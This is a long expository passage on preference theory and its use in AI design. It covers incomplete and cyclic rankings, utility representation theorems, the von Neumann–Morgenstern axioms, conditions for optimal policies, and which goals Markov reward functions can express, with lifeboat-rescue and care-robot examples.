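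Swapping only for a strictly better option avoids this error, but it can fail when even the strict preferences aren't transitive, as in the coxswain's case, where A ≻ B ≻ C but A ∼ C. The program can start with C, keep it when A comes up, swap it for B and finish with B, although A is better than B.

| Complete relation | Swapping for anything at least as good | Swapping only for something better |
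|---|---|---|
| Transitive | always ends at a best option | always ends at a best option |
| Only strict preference is transitive | can go wrong | always ends at a best option |
| Only acyclic | can go wrong | can go wrong |

A single pass through 1,000 options compares 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs. Without transitivity, a program may have to check the option it ends with against all the others and start again if that option loses a comparison.

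### Gaps still leave maximal options

The search in Sen's proof also works without completeness if the agent is looking for a maximal option. It moves to a strictly better option whenever there is one and stops when there is none. In any finite menu, the search ends at a maximal option if strict preference is acyclic. If there is a cycle, the options in it form a menu with no maximal option. So acyclicity of strict preference is necessary and sufficient for every finite menu to have a maximal option, as *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* also notes.

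Whether a maximal option is good enough depends partly on what else the agent could do. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. If the coxswain can't rank going north (A) against going south (B) and waits until she can, she in effect stays in harbour (C), which she considers worse than both.

The same distinction applies to moral arguments. According to *Reason and Justice*, a widely used approach treats ethical reasoning as incomplete until it reaches a conclusion at least as satisfactory as every other. If a conclusion only needs to have no better alternative, the coxswain can justify going north without showing that going north is at least as good as going south.

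### Hibbard's claim that gaps prevent a decision

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that machines should have utility functions, partly because an agent with other kinds of preferences might be unable to choose. He writes that an agent with incomplete preferences "may not have any way to decide between two possible actions". He distinguishes this from a tie by comparing a voter who knows nothing about two candidates with one who knows them well and considers them equally suited to office. He also claims that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to be able to choose actions.

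The first claim is true of an agent that accepts only best options. An agent that accepts maximal options still needs some way to pick between the two actions, but so does an agent facing a tie. Hibbard's agent takes the action with the highest expected value, and his formula doesn't determine which action it takes when two share that value. Whether the actions are tied or unranked, the agent can pick one arbitrarily.

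The second claim is too strong even for best options. If x ≻ y, y ∼ z and z ∼ x, the relation isn't transitive, but every menu still has a best option. Hibbard requires transitivity because preferences might otherwise form a cycle, but that reason supports only acyclicity, which is a weaker condition.

Hibbard has a better argument, that people who don't give powerful AI systems their complete preferences leave the remaining choices to "some non-human process". This is a good reason to tell a system about every preference people have, but a weaker reason to fill gaps where they have none, since the system's designers would have to invent a preference. An agent can also refer such a choice to a person, which is one of several rules for choosing among maximal options.

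### Checking a finite list

Suppose the committee that runs a lifeboat station wants to rank five scenarios. The station has one boat, so it can answer at most one call.

- Sailor: the crew takes a dying sailor off a freighter and saves his life.
- Rocks: the crew brings in four people who would otherwise survive with injuries.
- Boat: the crew tows in a drifting fishing boat.
- Whale: the crew frees a whale from a tangle of nets.
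- Harbour: the crew stays ashore.

The committee prefers Sailor and Rocks to each of the other three, but it can't rank Sailor against Rocks. It prefers Boat to Whale because the fishing boat is someone's livelihood, and Whale to Harbour because the whale is suffering. It also prefers Harbour to Boat, because crews should not risk their lives for property.

Four steps show whether these judgements form a complete order.

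1. Count the ranked pairs, including ties. A list of n scenarios has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for this list. The committee has ranked 9, so there is one gap.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each scenario and an arrow from the better scenario to the worse one in each ranked pair.
3. Search for cycles. Remove every scenario that no arrow points to, along with its own arrows, and repeat. If some scenarios remain and none of them can go, there is a cycle among them.
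4. Sort the scenarios once there are no gaps or cycles.

| Scenario | Arrows to | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor | Boat, Whale, Harbour | none |
| Rocks | Boat, Whale, Harbour | none |
| Boat | Whale | Sailor, Rocks, Harbour |
| Whale | Harbour | Sailor, Rocks, Boat |
| Harbour | Boat | Sailor, Rocks, Whale |

Step 3 removes Sailor and Rocks, then cannot continue because each of the remaining three has an arrow pointing to it from another of the three. These arrows form the cycle Boat ≻ Whale ≻ Harbour ≻ Boat.

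This committee has no ties. A designer whose list has ties should first merge each group of scenarios linked by ties into a single point. The relation isn't transitive if a strict preference then connects two scenarios within the same point, or if strict preferences between points form a cycle. This check catches the case of x ≻ y, y ∼ z and z ∼ x, which a search for strict cycles would miss.

Of the 31 possible menus, 9 have no best option. Eight of these contain both Sailor and Rocks, and the gap between those two leaves the crew with two maximal options. The ninth is the menu of Boat, Whale and Harbour, where the cycle leaves the crew with no maximal option. A gap lower in the ranking would affect fewer menus. In an otherwise complete order of five scenarios, a gap between the bottom two would leave only the menu of those two without a best option.

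If the committee changes only one answer to repair the cycle, it has to reverse that answer. Replacing Harbour ≻ Boat with a tie would remove the cycle, but Boat ≻ Whale ≻ Harbour would still require Boat ≻ Harbour. The committee's reasons can help it decide which answer to reverse. It considered the danger to the crew only when comparing Harbour with Boat, although freeing a whale is dangerous too. Suppose the committee adds the danger of each trip to the descriptions and finds that the trip to the fishing boat is fairly safe. It then reverses Harbour ≻ Boat, which gives the ranking Boat ≻ Whale ≻ Harbour.

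The committee could fill the gap by putting either Sailor or Rocks first or by declaring a tie, because the two compare in the same way with the other three scenarios. In any transitive relation, a designer can fill a single gap between x and y by putting x above y. This would cause a cycle only if a chain of preferences already led from y to x, and then transitivity would have ranked the pair. But she should add every preference that follows by transitivity before filling the next gap. In the earlier example with the owner's nets, B⁺ is better than B, and A has a gap with both. If the coxswain decides that A ≻ B⁺, then A ≻ B follows, and she can no longer put B above A.

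After thinking again, the committee decides that saving one life matters more than preventing four people's injuries. The repaired order is

Sailor ≻ Rocks ≻ Boat ≻ Whale ≻ Harbour.

Counting how many others each scenario beats is a quick way to check whether a complete relation without ties is an order. In an order of five scenarios, the counts must be 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Before the repairs, they were 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1.

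These checks test only the form of a ranking. Border imagines someone so afraid of odd numbers that he prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. His preferences form a complete order and would pass every check.

### When numbers can stand for the order

In a finite complete order, each scenario's utility can be the number of scenarios it is at least as good as, including itself. For the lifeboat station, this gives utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every scenario that y is at least as good as, so x's utility is at least as high as y's. If x ≻ y, x's utility is strictly higher, because x is included in its own count but not in y's.

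The same idea works for a countable set, meaning one whose members fit in a list s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, even if the list never ends. Let

u(x) = the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which x ≽ sₙ.

The sum is never more than 1, and the argument for finite orders still applies. Every complete order over countably many scenarios therefore has a utility function. Hibbard relies on this because his agent's outcomes are finite histories of actions and observations, and there are countably many of these.

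A single utility function can represent only a complete ranking, because any two numbers can be compared. Suppose A and B are both better than C, but the ranking doesn't compare A with B. If we number each scenario by counting the scenarios it is at least as good as, including itself, A and B get 2 and C gets 1, so A and B appear tied. To represent a ranking with such gaps, a designer can use several utility functions and let x ≽ y only when every function gives x at least as high a number as y.

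With uncountably many scenarios, even a complete order may have no utility function. Suppose a doctor compares treatments by the years of life they give, and by comfort only if the years are equal. Years can be any number from 0 to 50, and comfort any number from 0 to 1. If this lexicographic order had a utility function u, then for each number of years a, u(a, 1) would be greater than u(a, 0), with an interval between them. The intervals for different numbers of years couldn't overlap, because the doctor always prefers more years. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that is in no other interval. But there are uncountably many numbers of years and only countably many fractions, so u can't exist.

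The doctor can still choose from any finite menu by comparing years first, then comfort if years are tied. If she rounds years to the nearest tenth, a utility function such as years + 0.05 × comfort also becomes possible, because differences in comfort change the total by at most 0.05, while different numbers of years are at least 0.1 apart.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave general conditions for a utility function to exist. When scenarios are lists of a fixed number of continuous quantities, a complete order has a continuous utility function if the order is itself continuous. That means that for every x, the sets {y : y ≽ x} and {y : x ≽ y} are closed, or in other words contain the limit of any convergent sequence of their members. (Decision theorists also use "continuity" for a condition on probabilities, which matters only under risk.)

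The doctor's order isn't continuous. A treatment that gives 1/n years and no comfort ranks above one that gives no years and full comfort, however large n is. But as n grows, the first treatment approaches one that gives no years and no comfort, which ranks below the second.

Debreu's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. Suppose a policy ranks every scenario without pollution above every scenario with pollution, and ranks scenarios within each group equally. This ranking isn't continuous, because reducing pollution towards zero doesn't make a scenario any better until there is none left. But assigning 1 to scenarios without pollution and 0 to the rest gives a utility function.

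### Menus with infinitely many options

When a menu is infinite, even a complete order doesn't guarantee a best option. Suppose the lifeboat may travel at any speed below 30 knots and faster is always better. For every permitted speed there is a faster one, so none is best. Allowing exactly 30 knots solves the problem, unless the engine fails at that speed. Then the menu includes its upper limit, but the ranking changes abruptly at that limit, so there is still no best speed.

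These two failures suggest two conditions. The menu should be compact, which for lists of numbers means that it is bounded and contains all its limit points. For each option x, the set of options at least as good as x should be closed. If the relation is also reflexive, complete and acyclic, a best option exists. By Sen's result, any finite selection of options has a best member, which belongs to the "at least as good" set of every option in the selection. So any finite number of these sets have a member in common. Because the sets are closed and the menu is compact, all of them together also have a member in common, and that option is at least as good as everything on the menu.

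Mukherji (1977), in *The Existence of Choice Functions*, makes the same assumption that the "at least as good" sets are closed, and also finds that acyclicity is the crucial condition for compact menus to have best options.

Even if the relation has gaps, a compact menu has a maximal option when strict preference is acyclic and, for each x, the set of options worse than x is open, meaning that any option in the set stays worse than x after a small enough change. If no option were maximal, these sets would together cover the menu. Because the menu is compact, finitely many of them would cover it, say the sets of options worse than y₁, y₂, …, yₖ. But since strict preference is acyclic, some yⱼ is maximal among y₁, …, yₖ, so none of these sets contains it, which contradicts the claim that they cover the menu.

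Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) consider menus where each option has only finitely many others better than it. If strict preference is transitive, such a menu can't contain an endless series of improvements, because every later option in the series would be better than the first. They show that a much weaker condition than transitivity is enough, namely that from some starting point, every endless series of improvements must contain an option that is worse than both the next option and another further along.

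### Continuity can rule out gaps

A designer might expect to take a continuous model and simply allow gaps in it. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, showed that this often fails. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, restate his theorem and generalise it. A transitive relation must be complete if all of the following are true:

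- It contains at least one strict preference.
- For every x, the sets {y : y ≽ x} and {y : x ≽ y} are closed.
- For every x, the sets {y : y ≻ x} and {y : x ≻ y} are open.
- The space of scenarios is connected, meaning that it doesn't split into two separate non-empty open parts.

In a connected space, the only sets that are both open and closed are the empty set and the whole space. The proof uses this fact twice.

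First, suppose x ≻ y, and let W be the set of all z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z. W is open. It is also closed, because it equals the set of all z with z ≽ y or x ≽ z. If z ≽ y, then either z ≻ y, or y ≽ z and so x ≻ z, and in both cases z is in W. The case of x ≽ z is similar. W is therefore the whole space, so every scenario is better than y or worse than x.

Suppose there is a gap between v and w. By the first step, v is better than y or worse than x. If v ≻ y, the first step applied to v and y shows that w is better than y or worse than v. The gap means w isn't worse than v, so w is also better than y. Let L be the set of scenarios worse than both v and w. L is open and contains y. It is also closed, because it equals the set of all z with v ≽ z and w ≽ z. If such a z weren't worse than v, then z ≽ v, and w ≽ z would give w ≽ v, which is impossible because there is a gap between v and w. L is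 therefore the whole space, so v would be worse than itself. If v is worse than x instead, the same argument works with the set of scenarios better than both v and w.

Economists often regard continuity as a harmless technical assumption that no finite number of observations could refute. Schmeidler agreed that such conditions lack intuitive meaning in the behavioural sciences, but warned that they can imply "a very restrictive condition". His theorem shows that anyone who allows gaps in ethical preferences has to give up some other part of the model, though it doesn't show that those preferences are complete.

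One option is to give up part of continuity. Suppose each scenario has a score from 0 to 1 for people's safety and another for property saved, and x ≽ y when x scores at least as high as y on both. Then (0.5, 0.6) is better than (0.5, 0.5), but if the first scenario's safety score falls slightly below 0.5, neither is at least as good as the other. The set of scenarios better than (0.5, 0.5) is therefore not open, though the "at least as good" sets are still closed.

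*Connected Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) requires only the closed sets, and finds that in many models the gaps in the ranking still follow a pattern. In the safety and property example, any set of mutually comparable scenarios that can't be made larger forms an unbroken path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Any two comparable scenarios therefore have a series of intermediate ones between them, all comparable with one another.

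A designer can instead keep the open-set condition and drop the closed-set one. Schmeidler had done this himself in a 1969 economic model of consumers with incomplete preferences. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) explains that if he had assumed full continuity, his assumptions would have implied completeness, and his result would have followed directly from an earlier one.

The other possibility is a space that isn't connected. Suppose every scenario records whether anyone dies and a continuous amount of property damage. The scenarios then fall into two separate parts, those with a death and those without. A relation can rank scenarios by damage within each part and leave every pair across the parts unranked, without violating either half of continuity. But a theorem by Khan and Uyanık implies that if even one scenario in the first part is comparable with one in the second,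 the relation must be complete. A designer who keeps full continuity can therefore refuse all comparisons between scenarios with a death and scenarios without one, but can't refuse only some of them.

### Reading obligations off a ranking

An order over scenarios also determines what is obligatory and permissible, given a rule for reading it. In 1969 the logician Bengt Hansson proposed such a rule for conditional obligations. A feature q is obligatory given a condition p if q is present in all the best scenarios where p holds, and permissible given p if q is present in at least one of those best scenarios.

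Under the station's repaired order, the crew ought to save the sailor. If it isn't going to rescue any people, it ought to tow in the fishing boat. If it isn't going to do that either, it ought to free the whale. A single order gives both the primary duty and the duties that apply when someone neglects it, like the doctor's duty to apologize for missing an appointment.

The rule is demanding. It forbids bringing in the four people when the crew could save the sailor, just as it forbids staying in harbour. A designer who thinks the second-best scenario is sometimes acceptable has to draw the line between right and wrong lower in the ranking.

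If completeness fails, the rule can produce contradictory obligations. Before the committee ranked Sailor against Rocks, the full menu had no best scenario. Every feature is then present in "all the best scenarios", because there are none, so the crew would be obliged both to go to sea and to stay ashore, and nothing would be permissible. Using maximal scenarios avoids this. Sailor and Rocks are both maximal, so either rescue is permissible, neither is obligatory, and the crew ought to rescue someone. Logicians have developed Hansson's idea with both best and maximal scenarios, and Xavier Parent has surveyed the results.

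The second version gives sensible verdicts, but it violates a principle that holds for every complete order: if q is permissible, learning that q is true does not cancel any obligation. In a complete order, the best scenarios with q are the original best scenarios that have q, so they still have everything that all the original best scenarios had in common.

The coxswain's choice between going north (A), going south (B) and going south and recovering the nets (B⁺) shows how the principle can fail.

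| How A compares | Permissible at first | Permissible once the nets have sunk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with both B and B⁺ | A and B⁺ | A and B |
| Tie with B⁺, so better than B | A and B⁺ | A |

In both rows, she is at first obliged to recover the nets if she goes south, but she may go north and leave them. She then learns that the nets have sunk. If A and B⁺ tied, the obligation stands, and she must go north because she can no longer meet it by going south. If there was a gap, the obligation lapses and she may go south without the nets.

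## Extending the ranking to risk and to sequences of actions

The coxswain's order ranks scenarios, but she often won't know which scenario an action will lead to. Suppose there is fog to the north, and if she goes that way she has a 40% chance of reaching the four people (A). If she can't reach them, she has to turn back, with the same result as staying in harbour (C). If she goes south, she is certain to save the fishing boat (B). Her order A ≻ B ≻ C doesn't determine whether the gamble between A and C is better than B.

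She could give each scenario a utility and choose the action with the higher expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the scenarios it could lead to. But two utility functions that rank the scenarios in the same order can lead her to choose different actions.

| Utilities of A, B and C | Go north | Go south | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 | 2 | south |
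| 100, 2, 1 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1 = 40.6 | 2 | north |

With utilities of 3, 2 and 1, going north is better only if its chance of success is above 50%. With 100, 2 and 1, any chance above about 1% is enough.

A lottery is a probability distribution over scenarios, such as 40% A and 60% C. An order over scenarios settles some comparisons between lotteries. For example, 50% A and 50% C is better than 40% A and 60% C whichever utility function she uses. In general, every utility function that fits the order ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when, for each scenario X, the first gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as X. Economists call this stochastic dominance. It doesn't rank north against south, because north gives a higher chance of A and south gives a higher chance of something at least as good as B. A complete order over scenarios therefore gives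 only a partial order over lotteries, and completing it takes further moral judgements.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which a single utility function ranks every lottery. Let pL + (1 − p)N be the lottery that gives lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. There are four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the same as for scenarios, but now apply to all lotteries. The other two hold for any lotteries L, M and N:

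- Independence: if 0 < p < 1, then L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then for some p from 0 to 1, pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer to flip the first coin, however likely heads is. Continuity, here a condition on probabilities, requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one.

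According to the theorem, a preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same way. The function is unique up to multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. For example, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0, but not to 100, 2 and 1.

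The proof also shows how to find the utilities. The best scenario, A, gets utility 1 and the worst, C, gets 0. Continuity guarantees a break-even probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ties with B, and p is the utility of B. Any other scenario gets its utility the same way. By independence, replacing every scenario in a lottery with its break-even gamble on A and C gives an equally good lottery. The new lottery has only A and C as outcomes, and its chance of A equals the expected utility of the original. Since a higher chance of A is better, expected utility ranks all lotteries.

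The coxswain therefore has only one more question to answer: what chance of rescuing the people would be exactly as good as certainly saving the boat? The lifeboat committee's five scenarios would need three such probabilities. The axioms don't supply these probabilities. They also don't put different people's utilities on a common scale, so they can't justify averaging voters' scores.

### What the axioms rule out in ethics

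Completeness is more demanding for lotteries than for scenarios. Someone may be sure that A is better than B and B better than C, yet have no view on how likely A must be for a gamble between A and C to be as good as B. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable, and note that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. Transitivity rules out the doctor's cycle that came from ignoring small differences in life.

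Independence conflicts with a common view about fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben need a kidney equally, so giving it to Ann ties with giving it to Ben. Independence then implies that tossing a fair coin between them also ties with giving it to Ann, because the toss is an equal mix of two tied options. A doctor who prefers the toss because it is fairer violates the axiom. She can avoid this by treating "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because the doctor chose her" as different scenarios. As with the last apple, this is reasonable only if the difference matters morally, and here it plausibly does.

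Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Suppose the death of a lifeboat's crew is such an outcome. A successful rescue is better than staying in harbour, but a rescue attempt with any risk of the crew dying is worse. No probability of the crew dying makes the attempt exactly as good as staying in harbour, so continuity fails.

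The main problem for strict priority under risk is that every trip has some risk, so a rule that puts the crew's lives above everything else would keep the boat in harbour whenever harbour is perfectly safe. Accepting continuity means accepting that a small enough risk to the crew is worth taking to save four people.

### A complete order with no optimal policy

Many agents have to act several times, learning something after each action. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, represent such problems by what they call a Direct Preference Process. It consists of:

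- finite sets of observations and actions
- a fixed number of steps
- an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation, given everything that has happened so far
- a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are complete histories of observations and actions.

For a chatbot, the observations could be a user's messages and the actions could be its replies. A policy may depend on the whole history and may choose actions at random. A policy is optimal if, at every point the agent could reach, the lottery it gives from there is at least as good as the lottery any other policy gives from there.

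The paper's Proposition 14 shows that an optimal policy may not exist even if the order over lotteries is complete and transitive. In a simplified version of its example, an agent has two chances to press a button. After each, a light turns red or green with equal probability, whatever the agent did. The agent ranks lotteries as follows:

- If a lottery makes it certain that the agent didn't press the first time and the light then turned green, its score is the expected number of presses.
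- Otherwise, its score is minus the expected number of presses.

Every lottery has one score, so the order is complete and transitive. At the start, no policy can guarantee a green light, so the best plan is never to press. But if the agent doesn't press and the light turns green, what has happened so far is now certain, and pressing is better. So no policy is optimal at both the start and the second decision.

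An ordinary limit on risk can cause the same problem as that artificial ranking. Suppose four people need rescuing and there is a 20% chance of a storm. In calm weather, the crew is sure to rescue them safely. In a storm, there is a 40% chance that the crew dies and nobody is rescued. The station ranks all lotteries with at most a 10% risk to the crew above the rest. It ranks lotteries within that limit by the expected number of people rescued, and the others by the risk to the crew.

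| Plan | Risk to the crew, before the weather is known | Expected rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Launch only in calm weather | 0% | 3.2 |
| Launch in any weather | 8% | 3.68 |

Before the weather is known, the better policy is to launch in any weather, but once there is a storm, launching has a 40% risk and staying ashore is better. Again, no policy is optimal both before the weather is known and once there is a storm. Bowling and colleagues use a different example to show that a limit on an expected total can violate both independence and continuity.

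The station could still choose the plan that is best before the weather is known and make the crew keep to it. Proposition 14 therefore leaves the agent with something to choose, but it shows that the agent may have to either follow a plan that it later ranks below another or change the plan midway.

### Working backwards from the last decision

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that adding one condition, which they call consistency, guarantees an optimal policy. A complete order is consistent if, for all lotteries L, M and N and every p strictly between 0 and 1,

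L ≽ M implies pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

In a consistent ranking, mixing the same third lottery into two options never reverses the preference between them. It may turn a strict preference into a tie, which independence doesn't allow. The station's ranking is not consistent, because in a storm it places staying ashore above launching, but it reverses that preference when each is mixed with an 80% chance of a calm-weather rescue.

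Under Theorem 15, a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the agent never needs to choose at random. The ranking only has to cover lotteries over histories that can occur in the agent's environment.

The proof works backwards. At each possible last decision, the agent has a finite number of actions, so a complete order ranks at least one of them best. Once these choices are fixed, each action at the preceding decision leads to a known mixture of lotteries. The agent picks a best action there too, and continues back to the first decision.

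Consistency ensures that replacing one part of a mixture with something at least as good never makes the mixture worse. Repeating this for each part shows that no policy could do better by departing from these choices later. Choosing at random cannot help either, because a mixture of several actions' lotteries is never better than the best of them.

Suppose the station instead counts each rescue as 1 and the death of the crew as −10, and maximises expected utility. In a storm, launching is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6 and staying ashore is worth 0, so the crew stays ashore. In calm weather, launching is worth 4, so the crew launches. Before the weather is known, the policy of launching only in calm weather is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, while launching in any weather is worth 2.88. The plan that is best at the start is still best once the weather is known.

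The theorem also gives a test for an existing policy. The policy is optimal if, at every point the agent could reach, following it is at least as good as taking any one action there and then following it. The Bellman equations, which many learning programs use to find good policies, are a special case.

### Unacceptable risk and tie-breaking

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, which is the sum of the numerical rewards it receives at each step. A reward function expresses a ranking if one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected total reward is at least as high. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a reward function can express a ranking of lotteries over histories only if the ranking satisfies all four axioms. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe two rules that violate at least one axiom but are consistent,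 so each rule has an optimal policy even though no reward function expresses the rule.

The unacceptable-risk rule, which draws on work by Karsten Klint Jensen, singles out an event that the agent must avoid. If q is the probability of that event, the score of a lottery is

- its expected utility if q = 0
- βe^q if q > 0, where β is a number lower than every utility.

The paper allows any such β, but the rule works as intended only if β is negative. A higher risk then gives a lower score, and every lottery with some risk gets a lower score than every lottery with none.

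The tie-breaking rule uses two utility functions. The lottery with the higher expected value on the first function is better, and the second function matters only if those values are equal. For a lifeboat, the first could be the crew's chance of survival and the second the value of what the lifeboat achieves.

This table compares three plans, with β = −1. The last column gives the expected utility if the crew's death counts as −100.

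| Plan | Risk to the crew | Value if the crew survives | Unacceptable-risk score | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in harbour | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tow the fishing boat | 1% | 1 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Rescue four people | 1% | 4 | −1.01 | 2.96 |

The rules give three different rankings:

- Unacceptable risk: harbour ≻ tow ∼ rescue
- Tie-breaking: harbour ≻ rescue ≻ tow
- Expected utility: rescue ≻ harbour ≻ tow

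The unacceptable-risk rule violates independence. A safe rescue is better than a safe tow, but once both carry a 1% risk, they tie. This is a serious moral defect, because as soon as some risk is unavoidable, the agent no longer cares whether it saves four people or a boat. Tie-breaking avoids this defect and violates only continuity, not independence. However, like the unacceptable-risk rule, it keeps the crew in harbour.

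Shakerinava and colleagues show that a designer who accepts independence and wants a single infinitely bad outcome is committed to tie-breaking. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that if a ranking satisfies every axiom except continuity, a list of utilities can represent it, with the agent comparing their expected values lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues add the infinitely bad outcome and assume that continuity holds among safe lotteries. The agent then needs only two numbers: the probability of safety, which it compares first, and the expected utility given safety, which it compares only if those probabilities are equal.

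They also prove that such rankings have deterministic optimal policies in processes that can go on forever, if there are finitely many states and later rewards count for less. By contrast, an agent that must keep an expected total within a limit may have to choose at random.

In a single environment, a large penalty can often give the same ranking as tie-breaking. If the death of the crew counts as −1,000, the three plans have expected utilities of 0, −9.01 and −6.04, which puts them in the same order. But if a rescue has a 0.1% risk of killing the crew, its expected utility is about 3, and the crew launches. For any fixed penalty, there is a risk small enough to make a rescue better than staying in harbour. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler reward may be enough for a known environment, and that goals which can't be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice. For a lifeboat,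 the penalty seems closer to what most people would accept, because the crew should sometimes take a small risk.

### What reward functions can express

If a ranking satisfies all four axioms, a designer can always set the reward for each step to the change in utility it brings, as Bowling and colleagues point out. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. But the reward for a step may have to depend on everything that came before it, and most learning programs use a Markov reward function, in which the reward depends only on the most recent step.

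Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function exists if and only if the ranking satisfies the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t is put in front of two lotteries L and M. The fifth axiom requires that

u(t, then L) − u(t, then M) = γ(t) × (u(L) − u(M)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. A common first step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it, but can't reverse it. If γ(t) is 1 and two histories are equally likely, it makes no difference which of them the extra step delays.

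Duties that depend on the past can easily violate this axiom. A doctor should apologise if she missed an appointment, but not if she kept it. The first step therefore reverses the ranking of the two continuations, apologising and not apologising. No Markov reward function can express this ranking if the description of the later step omits whether she kept the appointment. Adding that fact to the description solves the problem.

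The agent also needs to remember the fact. For the complete and consistent rankings of Theorem 15, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an agent with limited memory has an optimal policy if and only if, whenever it can't tell several histories of the same length apart, at least one action is optimal after all of them. An agent that forgets whether it kept the appointment has no such action, so it has no optimal policy.

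Before Bowling and colleagues' paper, Abel, Dabney and colleagues published *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They studied three ways a designer can specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order over policies, or a partial order over trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. They found tasks of each type that no Markov reward function can express.

One of their examples has the same structure as this simple fairness problem. A care robot can take one patient into the garden in the morning and one in the afternoon. Ann and Ben should get one trip each, in either order. Let m be the reward for a morning trip and a the reward for an afternoon trip.

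| Morning | Afternoon | Total reward | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben | m(Ann) + a(Ben) | yes |
| Ben | Ann | m(Ben) + a(Ann) | yes |
| Ann | Ann | m(Ann) + a(Ann) | no |
| Ben | Ben | m(Ben) + a(Ben) | no |

The totals for the two fair plans add up to the same amount as the totals for the two unfair ones, so the fair plans can't both have a higher total than each unfair plan. The problem is the same whether the designer ranks policies or trajectories, because each policy here leads to exactly one trajectory.

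As with the apology, the solution is to make the reward depend on who went out in the morning. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards can't express an order with this pattern but reward machines can. A reward machine keeps a limited record of what has happened and uses it to set the reward.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, so the problem isn't limited to specially constructed examples. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all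 of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward function.

Gaps in the ranking are a separate problem, because a reward function, like any single utility function, ranks even the pairs that the designer left unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that treating all goals as reward maximisation means excluding goals with incomparable outcomes. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the data used to align AI systems with human values generally comes from forced choices, which can hide such gaps.

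Several reward functions together can express more tasks than one can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that, for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of reward functions can characterise it. Bowling and colleagues note that using several reward functions to express more tasks violates at least one of their axioms.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions represent the same goal if they produce the same ranking of policies. Abel and Ho restate the 2021 result as a claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward function can express. This claim is too strong, because in an environment with one state, we can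 express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 to each acceptable action and 0 to the others.

They list lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive goals among those that can express more than Markov rewards, but leave open which axioms goals should satisfy. The lifeboat examples suggest that a designer should not choose a type of goal by expressive power alone. A constrained goal can express the station's 10% limit on risk, but then no policy is optimal both before and after the crew learns the weather.

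## Judging whether a missing comparison is a defect

At first the lifeboat committee couldn't rank saving one dying sailor (Sailor) against bringing in four people who would otherwise survive with injuries (Rocks). It later ranked Sailor higher because it decided that the life mattered more. The committee may have finished work it had left incomplete, or it may have invented a ranking that the values at stake don't support.

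Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but doesn't assume that any two alternatives are comparable. He thought this assumption, completeness, was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. All of them are inaccurate as descriptions of people, but he wrote of completeness that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, starts from this remark and replaces the single utility function with a family of them.

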